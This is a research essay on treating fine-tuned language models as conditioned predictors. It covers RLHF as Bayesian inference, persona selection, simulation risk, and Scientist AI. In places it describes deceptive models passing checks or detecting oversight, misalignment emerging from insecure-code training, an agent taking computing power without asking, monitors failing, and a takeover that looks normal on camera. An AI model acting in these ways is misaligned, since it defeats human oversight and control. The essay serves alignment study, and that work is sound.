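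The mathematics comes from Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*. They first show what goes wrong with reward alone. The best strategy is then to produce the highest-scoring text every time, even if the reward is perfectly accurate. Developers usually prevent this by adding a penalty for departing from the pretrained model. Write p₀ for the pretrained model's distribution over texts, q for the fine-tuned model's, r(x) for the reward of text x, and β for the strength of the penalty. Training maximises

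𝔼_q[r(x)] − β · KL(q ‖ p₀),

where the KL divergence, KL(q ‖ p₀), is the average of ln(q(x)/p₀(x)) over texts drawn from q. It is zero when the two distributions are equal and positive otherwise. Now define

p\*(x) = p₀(x) · exp(r(x)/β) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to one. Substituting this into the objective turns it into

β · ln Z − β · KL(q ‖ p\*).

The first term doesn't depend on q, so the best choice is q = p\*. This has the form of Bayes' rule, with the pretrained model as the prior and exp(r(x)/β) in place of the evidence.

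For example, suppose a pretrained model answers a question carelessly 80% of the time and carefully 20% of the time. The careless answer gets a reward of 0 and the careful one a reward of 1. The odds of a careful answer start at 1 to 4, and training multiplies them by exp(1/β).

| Penalty strength β | Probability of the careful answer |
|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 20% |
| 1 | 40% |
| 0.5 | 65% |
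| 0.1 | 99.98% |

The reward becomes stronger evidence as the penalty weakens, and is almost conclusive when the penalty is weak. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) shows that when rewards are only 0 or 1, the target distribution approaches the pretrained model conditioned on a correct answer as the penalty coefficient β approaches zero. Sampling from the pretrained model and discarding every wrong answer would give the same distribution.

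Hubinger and colleagues suggest making the correspondence exact by using the logarithm of a probability as the reward. Suppose raters think the careful answer is 90% likely to be honest and the careless one 30% likely. With β equal to 1, the weights are 0.2 × 0.9 and 0.8 × 0.3, so the careful answer gets a probability of 43%. Bayes' rule gives the same probability that an answer is the careful one, given that it is honest.

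The reward still doesn't determine which condition the model will apply outside training. A model trained to be helpful might predict the words of a helpful AI, or of an AI that is pretending to be helpful. Both predictions get full reward in training.

### What would count against the hypothesis

Hubinger and colleagues' "RLHF conditioning hypothesis" is that RLHF leaves the model a predictor and changes only the condition it predicts under. They consider it plausible but uncertain, and describe two ways it could fail. First, a model that predicts a helpful agent has to represent that agent's planning, and training could then discard the prediction around it and let the planning choose the outputs directly. The second failure again concerns simplicity. A prompt supplies the condition, but fine-tuning has to store it in the model's weights, and a complicated condition may take more room than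 a simple selfish goal from which the model can work out how to earn reward.

Fitting Korbak and colleagues' formula doesn't show that a trained model is a predictor, because nearly any behaviour fits it. For any fine-tuned model q that only produces texts the pretrained model could have produced, setting r(x) equal to β · ln(q(x)/p₀(x)) makes q the target. A deceptive agent's outputs also have this form for some reward. The hypothesis has content only if somebody could state the condition in advance and the model must apply it in new situations as the pretrained model would.

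The 2023 paper suggests some tests. Researchers could check whether some prompt makes the pretrained model behave like the fine-tuned one, and whether a little more training restores abilities that fine-tuning seems to have removed. They could also look for signs of agency. In one test, researchers tell the model that people will try to carry out whatever it predicts, ask which experiment those people will run next and how it will turn out, and check whether the model tends to predict simple experiments. The researchers then repeat the question but say that they will ignore the answer.

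If a model behaves more like an agent than people do, that is some evidence against the hypothesis that it is a predictor, but it might be correctly predicting an unusually determined character. A deceptive agent could also pass all of these tests by answering as a predictor would.

### Mode collapse and over-optimisation

Hubinger and colleagues had two main pieces of evidence in 2023. The first came from work by Gao and co-authors on over-optimisation, which happens when a model keeps raising its score from a learned reward while the quality that the score should measure stops improving. At a given distance from the pretrained model, an explicit KL penalty raised the learned reward but not the real quality. Stopping training early seemed to work about as well. Hubinger and colleagues took this to suggest that the form of the restraint may not matter much, although the proof covers only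 the explicit penalty. They also pointed out that the hypothesis is about how a model generalises, and that reward curves are weak evidence of this.

Even with a KL penalty, a single large error in the reward can make a text likely that the pretrained model would almost never write. If the penalty's weight β is 0.05, a text that the pretrained model would write one time in a million needs a reward only 0.7 higher than an ordinary text's to become equally likely. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) argue in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that a KL penalty doesn't protect against heavy-tailed reward errors, whose probability falls more slowly than exponentially as their size increases.

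The second piece of evidence was mode collapse, in which a fine-tuned model gives a few kinds of answer and neglects others that are just as good. Hubinger and colleagues considered this weak evidence against the hypothesis, since the ideal update shouldn't cause it. Their explanation was that pretraining penalizes a model for leaving out things people write, while RLHF penalizes it for writing things people wouldn't.

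*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning Is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) changes how this evidence should be interpreted, because it shows that the ideal update often does collapse. Under p\*, the odds between two texts are their original odds multiplied by exp(difference in reward / β). With β at 0.001, which the paper describes as a common setting, a reward advantage of 0.1 multiplies the odds by about 10⁴³. If the rewards are equal, the original odds don't change. In a toy experiment, one correct answer began 15 times as likely as another and stayed that way after training.

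A model that always gives the same answer may have updated correctly on training rewards that amounted to overwhelming evidence for that answer. A more informative test is whether equally rewarded answers have the same odds relative to each other as they did before training.

Real training probably doesn't achieve this. Dymetman gives an example with five possible answers, three of them correct. The pretrained model assigns the correct answers probabilities of 0.10, 0.22 and 0.18, which become 0.20, 0.44 and 0.36 after conditioning on a correct answer. Suppose a network can't represent this distribution exactly and can only learn one of two approximations. One keeps nearly the right proportions and is correct 93% of the time, while the other puts 88% of its probability on a single answer and is correct 98% of the time. For any β below about 0.06, the second scores better on the objective,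 although it is much further from the conditioned model.

*ARMOR* (2026) reports a similar pattern in language models. A stronger penalty greatly reduced KL(q ‖ p₀), which training controls, but KL(p₀ ‖ q) fell much more slowly. This second divergence is large when the fine-tuned model no longer writes things the pretrained model would write.

Dymetman also cites several studies of models trained on questions with checkable answers. These models are more often right on the first attempt, but given many attempts they sometimes solve fewer problems than the pretrained model. This is hard to reconcile with exact conditioning. In the formula, rewarding correct answers raises the chance of a correct answer on every question where the pretrained model had any chance, so the trained model should do at least as well however many attempts each model gets. The formula covers only the questions used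 in training, so a loss on new questions might be a failure to generalise. Even so, these models have lost part of the distribution that a user of conditioned prediction would want to sample from.

Developers also have a reason to weaken the penalty. In *PrAg-PO* (2026), a larger penalty delayed the collapse of training on mathematics problems but gave much lower accuracy. Dymetman notes that some recent recipes omit the penalty, in which case Korbak and colleagues' result no longer applies. According to *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the pressure to collapse comes from maximising expected reward, and the penalty only counteracts it.

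### Assistants as predicted characters

A looser version of the hypothesis has held up better. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) propose that pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters, and that later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. On this view, one can predict the effect of a training example by asking what sort of character would give the answer it contains.

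Their best evidence comes from experiments in which narrow training had broad effects. Researchers trained a model to write insecure code in reply to ordinary programming requests, and it began to express wishes to harm people or take over the world. This didn't happen when the training requests explicitly asked for insecure code. The code was the same in both cases, but only the unrequested flaws suggest a malicious author.

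In another experiment, a model fine-tuned to use archaic bird names gave the number of US states as 38, which was correct in the 1880s. The model seems to have inferred a date from the vocabulary and applied it to an unrelated question, which is very close to what conditioning should do. By contrast, putting a different year in the prompt barely changed the year implied by a model's verb tenses, so fine-tuning may be the more thorough way to set a date.

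Jose and Stastny's result fits less well. Their models behaved worse after being rewarded for cheating, even though the documents they were trained on should have stopped the cheating from suggesting a bad character.

Marks and colleagues also review studies of models' internal activity. In GPT-4o, researchers found a pattern that strongly controls the broad misbehaviour and also appears when the model processes quotations from morally dubious characters in its pretraining data. Other researchers found directions for traits such as "evil" and sycophancy, which respond to both prompts and training. An axis that separates the Assistant from other characters already exists in pretrained models, where it seems to represent helpful, professional people. These findings suggest that fine-tuning mostly draws on what the model learned in pretraining. But Marks and colleagues acknowledge that patterns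 left over from pretraining may also be the easiest for researchers to recognise.

They nevertheless think that treating fine-tuning purely as conditioning is too strong, partly because of an experiment with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The prompt was a user message offering the model a task that depended on a coin toss, with heads for a probability puzzle and tails for a plan to poison a city's water supply. The message stopped just before the user reported the result. Sonnet 4.5 continued with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across 50 versions, with different tasks and with heads and tails swapped, the model consistently favoured the result that led to the task it preferred. The pretrained model it came from usually gave each side about 50%.

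A fair coin flip doesn't depend on which task Claude likes, and the model was predicting the user's words, not the Assistant's. Marks and colleagues offer several explanations. The model itself might have preferences, the Assistant's traits might carry over to other characters, or the model might have learned to expect stories to go the way the Assistant would like. The result is bad for forecasting under any of these explanations, because the fine-tuned model gave a wrong probability and the pretrained one didn't. Such an error would also be hard to notice in a long text about an imaginary world.

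Some evidence suggests that a fine-tuned model is still a predictor. When Claude Opus 4.6 was given a request for a poem about cats as plain text, without the usual conversation format, it continued the text as if the request were part of a data file, much as a pretrained model would. One study that Marks and colleagues cite found that under 1% of the internal features it examined were specific to the fine-tuned model. But even so few features could matter a great deal, and they tended to involve refusals, false information and the model's emotions.

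A model can also mislead its users without any of its characters lying. Marks and colleagues imagine developers who train a model to deny knowing what happened at the 2024 Olympics. The model might learn to play a well-informed character who lies only about this subject. Or it might learn to switch to a character whose knowledge ends in 2020, and who honestly doesn't know, whenever the subject comes up. Checking only whether the character is honest would miss the second case.

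### Models trained heavily by reinforcement learning

Most of this evidence comes from models whose fine-tuning was small next to their pretraining. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* argues that this no longer holds, because reinforcement learning now uses at least as much computing power as pretraining, on very different data. The character that earlier training selected may then drift in ways that are hard to predict. A commenter on *the persona selection model* points out that reinforcement learning on this scale in the *AI 2027* scenario distorts the existing character instead of switching to another one, which is all that conditioning can do.

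Marks and colleagues accept that more reinforcement learning gives a model more opportunity to develop aims that belong to no character. Networks starting from random weights have learned to play chess and Go at a superhuman level from reward alone, so agency doesn't require a predicted character. Evidence conflicts on how much new ability fine-tuning adds to language models. In one study, models struggled to learn unfamiliar encryption schemes, while in another, small models seemed to learn to solve hard chess puzzles from scratch. Marks and colleagues say, from impression rather than measurement, that their account didn't become noticeably worse at predicting assistants' behaviour during 2025, when the use of reinforcement learning grew substantially.

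Hubinger, who co-wrote the 2023 argument, is more worried about this stage than about pretraining. In 2024 he gave a 10–15% chance that fine-tuning would select a misaligned character with catastrophic results, and a 20–25% chance that enough training on long tasks in the real world would produce a misaligned agent. Training a model to run a company for years, for example, would reward it for gathering money and influence, whatever its final goal. In late 2025 he still thought the problem with long tasks had barely begun to appear, because developers did little training of that kind. He also expects that as models improve, the characters that earn the most reward will be based less on fiction about AI and more on the model's own guess at how a real superintelligence would behave. If so, a model could write like a malign AI while remaining a perfect predictor.

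One commenter on *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* finds the record more encouraging. The commenter thinks current systems are more like large numbers of people than ruthless optimisers, and doubts that training on long tasks will be enough to change that.

*Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) states the same equivalence for an agent's whole course of action, rather than a single answer, with the reward at the end. The match is approximate when chance affects the result, because in practice an agent chooses its actions but not how chance events turn out. Conditioning on success alone produces something like planning. Suppose the model predicts that an agent would normally ask for permission 90% of the time, succeeding in 1% of those cases, and take extra computing power without asking 10% of the time, succeeding in 50% of those cases. Among the successful records, the agent took the computing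 power in about 85% of cases. A pure predictor asked to continue a record that ends in success would therefore usually have the agent take it too. So even if the hypothesis is true of a heavily trained model, the condition it has learned may be dangerous.

### Why incentives can't replace the check

Armstrong assumed a self-interested agent and relied on erasures to control its incentives, so he didn't need to know that his oracle was a harmless predictor. But erasures control only an agent that wants the reward. An oracle that wants paperclips could slant its answers to get people to make more of them. If people read 999 of every thousand answers and the automatic scorer gets the other one, slanting them all lowers the oracle's score only on that one.

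Regular scoring might still train such an aim away, if the oracle acts on it often enough for the errors to show. Hubinger and colleagues don't want to depend on such checks, because a deceptive model might detect when a check is coming, need only one unchecked answer to do serious harm, or act despite the risk of being caught. A model that describes imaginary worlds is even harder to check, because there is usually no outcome to compare with its answer. Hubinger and colleagues would rather prevent a deceptive model from arising, and use tools that examine a model's internal activity to confirm that none has. Existing studies can identify traits such as malice or sycophancy, but a user of conditioned prediction would also need to know what the model treats as the source of its data.

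## Deciding whether to use conditioned prediction at all

A developer who is sure that a model is a predictor still has to decide whether conditioning it is worth the trouble. Conditioning requires great care and rules out many requests, and developers who train agents don't accept these limits.

### The most that predicted people can do

If a condition keeps AI authors out of the predicted world, the model can write only what people could have produced. Hubinger and colleagues accept this limit, which they call "max human". It includes any task that some group of highly capable people could do under perfect conditions in a reasonable time, such as five years. If the model is asked for more than any human society could achieve, it will almost certainly predict an AI author, so the method must stop working at some level of ability.

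The hope for conditioned prediction depends on timing. If the first models able to change the course of AI development fall below the limit, people could use them to work out how to align the next ones, which may be above it. A modest first use might be to predict the work of a single researcher who has slept well and is in a good mood, day after day. Researchers' best days are much better than their worst, so a long run of best days would be valuable even if no single day's work were remarkable.

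Restricting a model to predicting people already matters in mathematics. Five more years of human work would probably not have produced all the results that AI systems proved in 2026, so a restricted model would have to do worse on such problems than it could without the restriction.

### Asking for no more than the model can deliver

An improbable request makes the model more likely to predict an AI author, whether or not the model can produce what the user wants. If the best a model can write is a good workshop paper, a prompt for a full solution to alignment yields a workshop paper at best, and the user has taken the extra risk without getting better work. Hubinger and colleagues therefore advise asking for work at the level of the model's actual ability.

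To find that level, a user lists conditions, each less likely than the one before, and tests them in order until the quality of the output stops rising. For instance, the list might be a paper by one competent researcher, a paper by a leading team, and the results of five years' cooperation between laboratories. If the third condition gives no better work than the second, the user keeps the second.

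The procedure needs a reliable measure of quality. A proof checker can supply one in mathematics, but a grade for an alignment proposal partly measures how convincing the proposal looks, and a manipulative text could score very well. Rising grades are therefore poor evidence that the next condition is safe. To find the useful point, the user also has to try at least one condition beyond it.

If a user tries prompts until the results look good, without knowing what situation each prompt leads the model to predict, the search selects text for its effect on the reader. RLHF does much the same, so conditioning used this way is no safer than RLHF.

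Hubinger and colleagues also consider decision transformers, models that first predict a reward and then an output that would earn it. A user can request a particular level of quality from these models instead of the highest available, but a careless user could just as easily request a reward far above any in the training data.

### Three ways to fail

Lucassen and Hubinger divide the ways a plan can fail into three risks. The first is running out of time, when people do too little and somebody else's AI causes a catastrophe. The second is simulation risk, when people ask for something so unlikely that the model predicts a malign AI. The third covers all other harm from acting, such as a human-written plan that goes wrong or a predictor that turns out to be a deceptive agent.

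Conditioning lowers some of these risks but raises simulation risk. In 2022, simulation risk was close to zero because nobody was running such predictions, so there was room to increase it in exchange for reducing other risks. Suppose the chance of running out of time is 60%, the chance of other harm is 30%, and the risks are independent. Without any predictions, the chance of success is 0.4 × 0.7, or 28%. If predictions cut the first risk to 50% but add a 10% simulation risk, the chance of success becomes 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.9, or 31.5%. Moving percentage points from the larger of these two risks to the smaller keeps improving the chance of success until the two are equal.

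Their example about time gives a more dramatic result. Suppose people expect alignment to be solved in 35 years and artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI with roughly human-level ability across most tasks, to be built in 25, each with a standard deviation of 5 years. If the two times are independent and normally distributed, alignment comes first about 8% of the time. If predicted research saves ten years, the chance rises to 50%, before subtracting simulation risk. On these figures, the predictions would be worth using even with an 84% chance of a malign author, mostly because the chance of solving alignment first is so low without them.

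### When predicting a success beats hoping for one

Lucassen and Hubinger also compare carrying out a plan with predicting a world where it succeeded and copying the results. Let c be the chance that the plan would succeed in reality. Let n be the chance that the model would predict a world without a malign AI if the user set no condition. They assume that our own world contains no malign AI yet, that a malign AI would make any condition come true, and that reading its text is always fatal. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the predicted success is genuine is

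nc / (nc + 1 − n).

This is the earlier calculation for malign authors, seen from the other side. If a genuine prediction guarantees success, the user should predict the plan instead of carrying it out whenever this number is greater than c, which happens when

c < 2 − 1/n.

| Chance of success in reality | Predicted, n = 0.99 | Predicted, n = 0.9 | Predicted, n = 0.6 | Predicted, n = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
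| 1% | 50% | 8% | 1.5% | 1.0% |
| 10% | 91% | 47% | 13% | 9% |
| 50% | 98% | 82% | 43% | 33% |
| 90% | 99% | 89% | 57% | 47% |

Prediction helps most when a plan is unlikely to work and the model assigns a high probability, n, to no malign AI existing. For a very unlikely plan, prediction multiplies the chance of success by about n/(1 − n), which is 99 when n is 0.99 and 9 when n is 0.9. When n is 0.9, a plan with a 90% chance of success is slightly more likely to succeed if carried out in reality. Prediction is never better than carrying out the plan in reality if n is 0.5 or less.

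When the user has another plan, the same reasoning implies that the condition's probability must exceed the odds of a malign AI multiplied by the other plan's odds of success. With n at 0.9, the odds of a malign AI are 1 to 9, so the condition needs a probability above 11% if the other plan has a 50% chance of success, or above 1.2% if it has a 10% chance. Lucassen and Hubinger warn against going anywhere near this limit, because doing so requires extraordinary confidence in the estimates.

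When a plan has several steps, the user has to decide how much of it to put in one prompt. Suppose an easy step has a 90% chance and an independent hard step has a 10% chance, with n again at 0.9.

| Approach | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| Predict both steps together | 45% |
| Carry out the easy step, predict the hard one | 43% |
| Predict each step separately | 42% |
| Carry out both steps | 9% |
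| Predict the easy step, carry out the hard one | 9% |

Predicting two independent steps together always beats predicting one and carrying out the other. But predicting them separately is better when each step is very unlikely. If each has a 1% chance, one combined prediction succeeds about 0.09% of the time and two separate ones about 0.7%. Each separate prediction carries its own risk of a malign author, but its prompt is much less improbable than the combined one.

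### Whether the method works only in safe worlds

According to the formula, conditioning can succeed even in worlds that were not already going to be safe, although Hubinger and colleagues had raised the possibility that it can't. There may be no malign AI today even if someone is very likely to build one within ten years. For a prediction that covers a short period, n could then be 0.9 while the chance of a good outcome in reality is only 10%, and predicting that outcome would raise the chance to 47%. A longer predicted period would lower n.

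The predicted people also have an easier task, because they only have to write down a solution, whereas people in reality must also implement it. For example, a few researchers who survived a nuclear war might solve alignment but have no computers on which to use the solution, while a reader in our world would have them. The formula uses the same c for both cases, so it understates this benefit.

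It also overstates the benefit by counting a written solution as a complete success. If people had only a one in five chance of putting the solution into practice in time, the 47% would fall to about 9%, just below the 10% chance without prediction. How much conditioning helps therefore depends on whether the main obstacle is finding a solution or putting it into practice.

Hindsight can help researchers find a good condition that is also fairly likely. If they learn that they chose the wrong approach years ago for an accidental reason, they can train a model on data from before the choice and have it predict a world where they chose better. That world may have been nearly as likely as the real one.

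A malign AI might not be able to match every condition, and Adam Jermyn suggested in a comment on the post that users could exploit this by choosing at random among ten equally useful conditions. Lucassen replied with an example of four mutually exclusive events, each with a probability of 1/8. A malign AI that picks one of the four at random matches the user's choice 1/4 of the time, so conditioning on the chosen event doubles the odds that the AI is malign. Conditioning only on one of the four having happened, which has a probability of 1/2, also doubles the odds. Choosing at random is therefore no better than using the broader condition in this example, though Lucassen wanted a proof before giving up on the idea.

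The charge does hold when the model predicts that a malign AI probably already exists. Nobody seems to have measured n for a current model, and a user can't reliably find it by asking the model, because a malign author might write the answer.

### Other people's prompts

These calculations assume a careful user. Hubinger and colleagues expect most developers to copy the kind of model that the leading laboratory has shown to work, because training a different kind is expensive. But trying a different prompt costs almost nothing. Even someone on a careful team might ask about their great-grandchildren out of curiosity, or about share prices in the year they plan to retire, and read something that a malign AI wrote.

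Other users might want harmful text. A government could ask for weapon designs from a world where war had prevented AGI, and terrorists could ask for the virus from a world where a pandemic had prevented it. A developer would need strong security and some control over what its own staff ask, and would have to achieve something important before rivals had equally good models. Hubinger and colleagues consider this one of the largest difficulties with the approach.

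Even careful use can limit later use. People who act on a prediction may do things that look strange to anyone who doesn't know about the predictor. Evidence of these actions slightly raises the probability a later model assigns to a manipulative AI being involved, so its users have to choose less improbable conditions. Hubinger and colleagues therefore prefer a few reasonable-looking actions with broad effects to many odd ones.

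### The cost of predicting only people

A model that predicts what a helpful human assistant would say will claim to be human when asked. The prediction is correct, but it misleads the user about the system. Hubinger and colleagues suggest predicting a person who is pretending to be an AI, or having a second model rewrite the answers. Both fixes add an odd condition to the prediction. If the model is an agent rather than a predictor, training it to claim to be human also trains it to lie.

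The limits on the model's reasoning are a more serious drawback. Models solve harder problems when they write out intermediate steps, and Hubinger and colleagues correctly expected competitive systems to need this. But a model that predicts a person's notes has to divide the problem as a person would, even if other steps would suit the model better. The user could describe a person with the model's strengths and weaknesses, but the model might then infer that this "person" is an AI. The user could instead have the predicted person divide the work for an AI to do, but that puts an AI back into the predicted world.

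Prediction has two smaller drawbacks that are easier to reduce. A model uses some of its capacity to predict details such as synonyms and punctuation, but a prompt that fixes the style leaves fewer of these details to predict. An agent might also manage its attention better than a predictor does, though Hubinger and colleagues reply that any strong predictor must also select what to work out in detail and what to ignore.

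### What developers built instead

By 2026, developers were deploying models as agents that tell users they are AI, use tools and do research themselves. Only some of the assumptions that Hubinger and colleagues made in 2023 about whether conditioning could be competitive have held up.

| Assumption in 2023 | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Language models would be the first very capable systems | Held |
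| Pretraining would use most of the computing power | No longer holds, since reinforcement learning uses at least as much |
| Fine-tuning would mainly bring out existing abilities | Disputed |
| Competitive systems would need step-by-step reasoning | Held, but developers don't require it to resemble a person's |
| Careful predictors would match agents up to the human limit | Untested, because developers built agents |

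*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) shows what such agents can do for alignment. The study, from Anthropic's fellowship programme, used agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 to reduce ten faults in open models with roughly 2 to 7 billion parameters. The faults included deception, agreeing with users' false beliefs, and obeying disguised harmful requests. Five agents worked on each fault for up to 48 hours. Each agent proposed a training method, wrote it up before seeing any results, trained the model for about half an hour, and posted the score so that the other agents could build on it.

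To score above zero, a method had to improve results on every one of several tests. Methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities also failed the evaluation. For all ten faults, the top method improved results on a test the agents had never seen. The methods chosen for further testing also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

Twenty-eight experienced safety researchers spent up to eight hours each developing ideas for seven of the faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea for all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. According to Anthropic's summary of the study (2026), the agents closed 85% of the gap between the original model and a perfect score on deception, while the researchers closed 20%. An agent cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a researcher.

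The comparison favours the agents, because the researchers couldn't test and revise their ideas. The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150 attempts, so it includes some luck. Chen and colleagues therefore don't treat the comparison as a direct contest. But they started 30 runs from a researcher's idea, and these did no better than runs in which the agents chose their own direction.

The human entries give a rough idea of what conditioned prediction would have produced. A perfect prediction of what these 28 people would write in eight hours would have contained the same ideas, which lost for all seven faults. A better prompt would give the predicted researchers months to experiment, but the model would then have to predict the results of their experiments without running them. The agents ran theirs and got results that weren't in the training data. They also built on one another's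 results over many rounds, which conditioning largely rules out.

An earlier Anthropic study (2026) also found that agents do well when they have a clear score. After a total of 800 hours of work, which cost about $18,000, the agents' methods closed 97% of the gap between a baseline and a model trained on correct labels.

Chen and colleagues chose faults that public tests can measure, and they note that an automated researcher is more dangerous where a person has to judge its work and may miss its errors. People wanted conditioned prediction mainly for work that a person has to judge, such as a proposal for aligning much more capable systems. The study therefore greatly weakens the case for using conditioned prediction for measurable problems but provides little evidence about the others. For those, conditioned prediction also lacks a test and is supported only by an argument that a trustworthy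 person would have written the answer.

The agents' safety depends on outside controls. The operating system kept them from accessing the hidden test data, and a monitor read their code to reject methods that copied a stronger model or trained on test questions. The monitor was also Claude Opus 4.8, so it would offer weak protection if that model were misaligned.

### Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio's "Scientist AI" programme, the closest current work to conditioned prediction, starts from the view that training agents by reward is dangerous. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* compares such an agent to a bear cub trained to do tricks for fish, which can take the fish from its trainer once it is grown. Similarly, an agent that understood its training could take control of the reward. The paper instead proposes a system that explains its data and estimates probabilities without pursuing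 goals. People could use it for science, for checking the actions of agents, and for research on building safer AI.

Bengio and colleagues, many of them at his research organisation LawZero, based part of the later design on work on oracles, particularly a proposal by Babcock and co-authors to disconnect an oracle from the effects of its answers. Earlier researchers mostly tried to contain a finished superintelligence, whereas Bengio and colleagues aim to train a system that never develops preferences about the effects of its answers.

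Another difference is that the design estimates how likely a claim is to be true, whereas a conditioned language model predicts how a text continues. Before training, a program converts each source into a statement about who said what, and when. An article announcing that somebody has solved alignment becomes a record that a certain site published that claim on a certain date. Only direct measurements, proofs and computed results enter the data as facts. During training, a second component, called the Explainer, proposes hidden facts that might account for each record. These must include whether the claim itself is true, so a user can later ask how likely it is that alignment has been solved.

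If this works, it partly solves the problem of the diamond and the camera, because users can ask about the world as well as about what people would write. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that a model may still have knowledge that it can't express in words. They specify what the conversion must achieve but don't provide a finished method. Because the predictor doesn't start from a pretrained language model, the record of existing models provides little evidence about how well it would work.

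The programme's treatment of self-influence has changed. The 2025 paper suggests predicting an imagined world in which the system doesn't exist or has no effect, which is close to Armstrong's approach. The 2026 design keeps the influence and leaves the choice of forecast to a separate program with written rules. If no forecast would come true once published, that program can publish the one that comes closest, but this isn't always useful. If officials prevent an outbreak whenever its forecast probability exceeds 50%, the closest forecast is 50%, which is wrong by 50 points. Separate forecasts for what happens if officials act and if they don't would be more useful.

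Bengio and colleagues also suggest creating small situations in which published predictions change outcomes, and adding the results to the training data. This would give the predictor examples of its own influence, which ordinary pretraining lacks, without rewarding it for using that influence.

### When people follow the predictor's plans

A predictor can still help achieve a goal if people follow its plans. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* concedes that somebody could turn the system into an agent by asking how to achieve a goal, carrying out the answer, reporting what happened and asking again. A commenter on the paper's announcement thought the paper drew too sharp a line between agents and other systems. A program that only rates chess moves becomes a chess player as soon as somebody plays the moves it rates highest, even though the program itself has not changed.

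One reply is that how people use an answer doesn't determine how the system chose it. An agent chooses its outputs for their effects, so if people plan to block one route to its goal, it picks another. A truthful predictor gives the same answer to a factual question whatever people intend to do with the answer, as long as the answer doesn't affect the facts. This is a good reason to reject the claim that any oracle people listen to is as dangerous as an agent.

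But the reply doesn't make every question safe. If somebody asks for the robot code most likely to achieve a goal and installs it without reading it, the question has selected code for how well it achieves the goal. Conditioning a language model on success selects its output in the same way, as with the agent that took computing power without asking.

A co-author of the 2025 paper answered the commenter by treating agency as a matter of degree. Training is more likely to produce a dangerous agent when it rewards outcomes in the world, measures them over long periods and gives the system constant feedback. Training a system on a company's share price over several years would be near the top of the scale. Current reinforcement learning for language models is lower, and training that scores only the output itself is at the bottom. This supports preferring predictors to agents, but it doesn't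 show that a predictor is safe in every use.

The commenter also objected that imagining a world without the system's influence doesn't help if several systems cooperate. A second objection was that several complete accounts of the world might fit the same data, so a sufficiently capable system could choose among them for its own reasons without anyone noticing. Bengio and colleagues answer the second objection with their bound on dangerous predictors, but the bound covers only a single predictor, so it doesn't address the first.

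Much of the interest in Scientist AI is now in using it as a guard. *AI Safety: Not Optional, Not Later* (2026) describes a predictor that supervises agents as part of a system of independent checks. For example, if an agent proposes a software patch, the predictor estimates the likely consequences before anyone installs it. In the LawZero design, the surrounding program withholds any output whose estimated risk of harm is too high. Bengio and colleagues note that the combined system may be an agent even though the predictor isn't, and their safety argument doesn't cover the agent part of that system.

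In 2023, Hubinger and colleagues suggested a similar use for a conditioned language model. Before releasing a new AI system, its developers would have the model predict what the world would look like afterwards. They could act on a prediction of disaster, but they couldn't rely on a prediction that all would be well, because an AI that had taken over might make everything look normal on camera.
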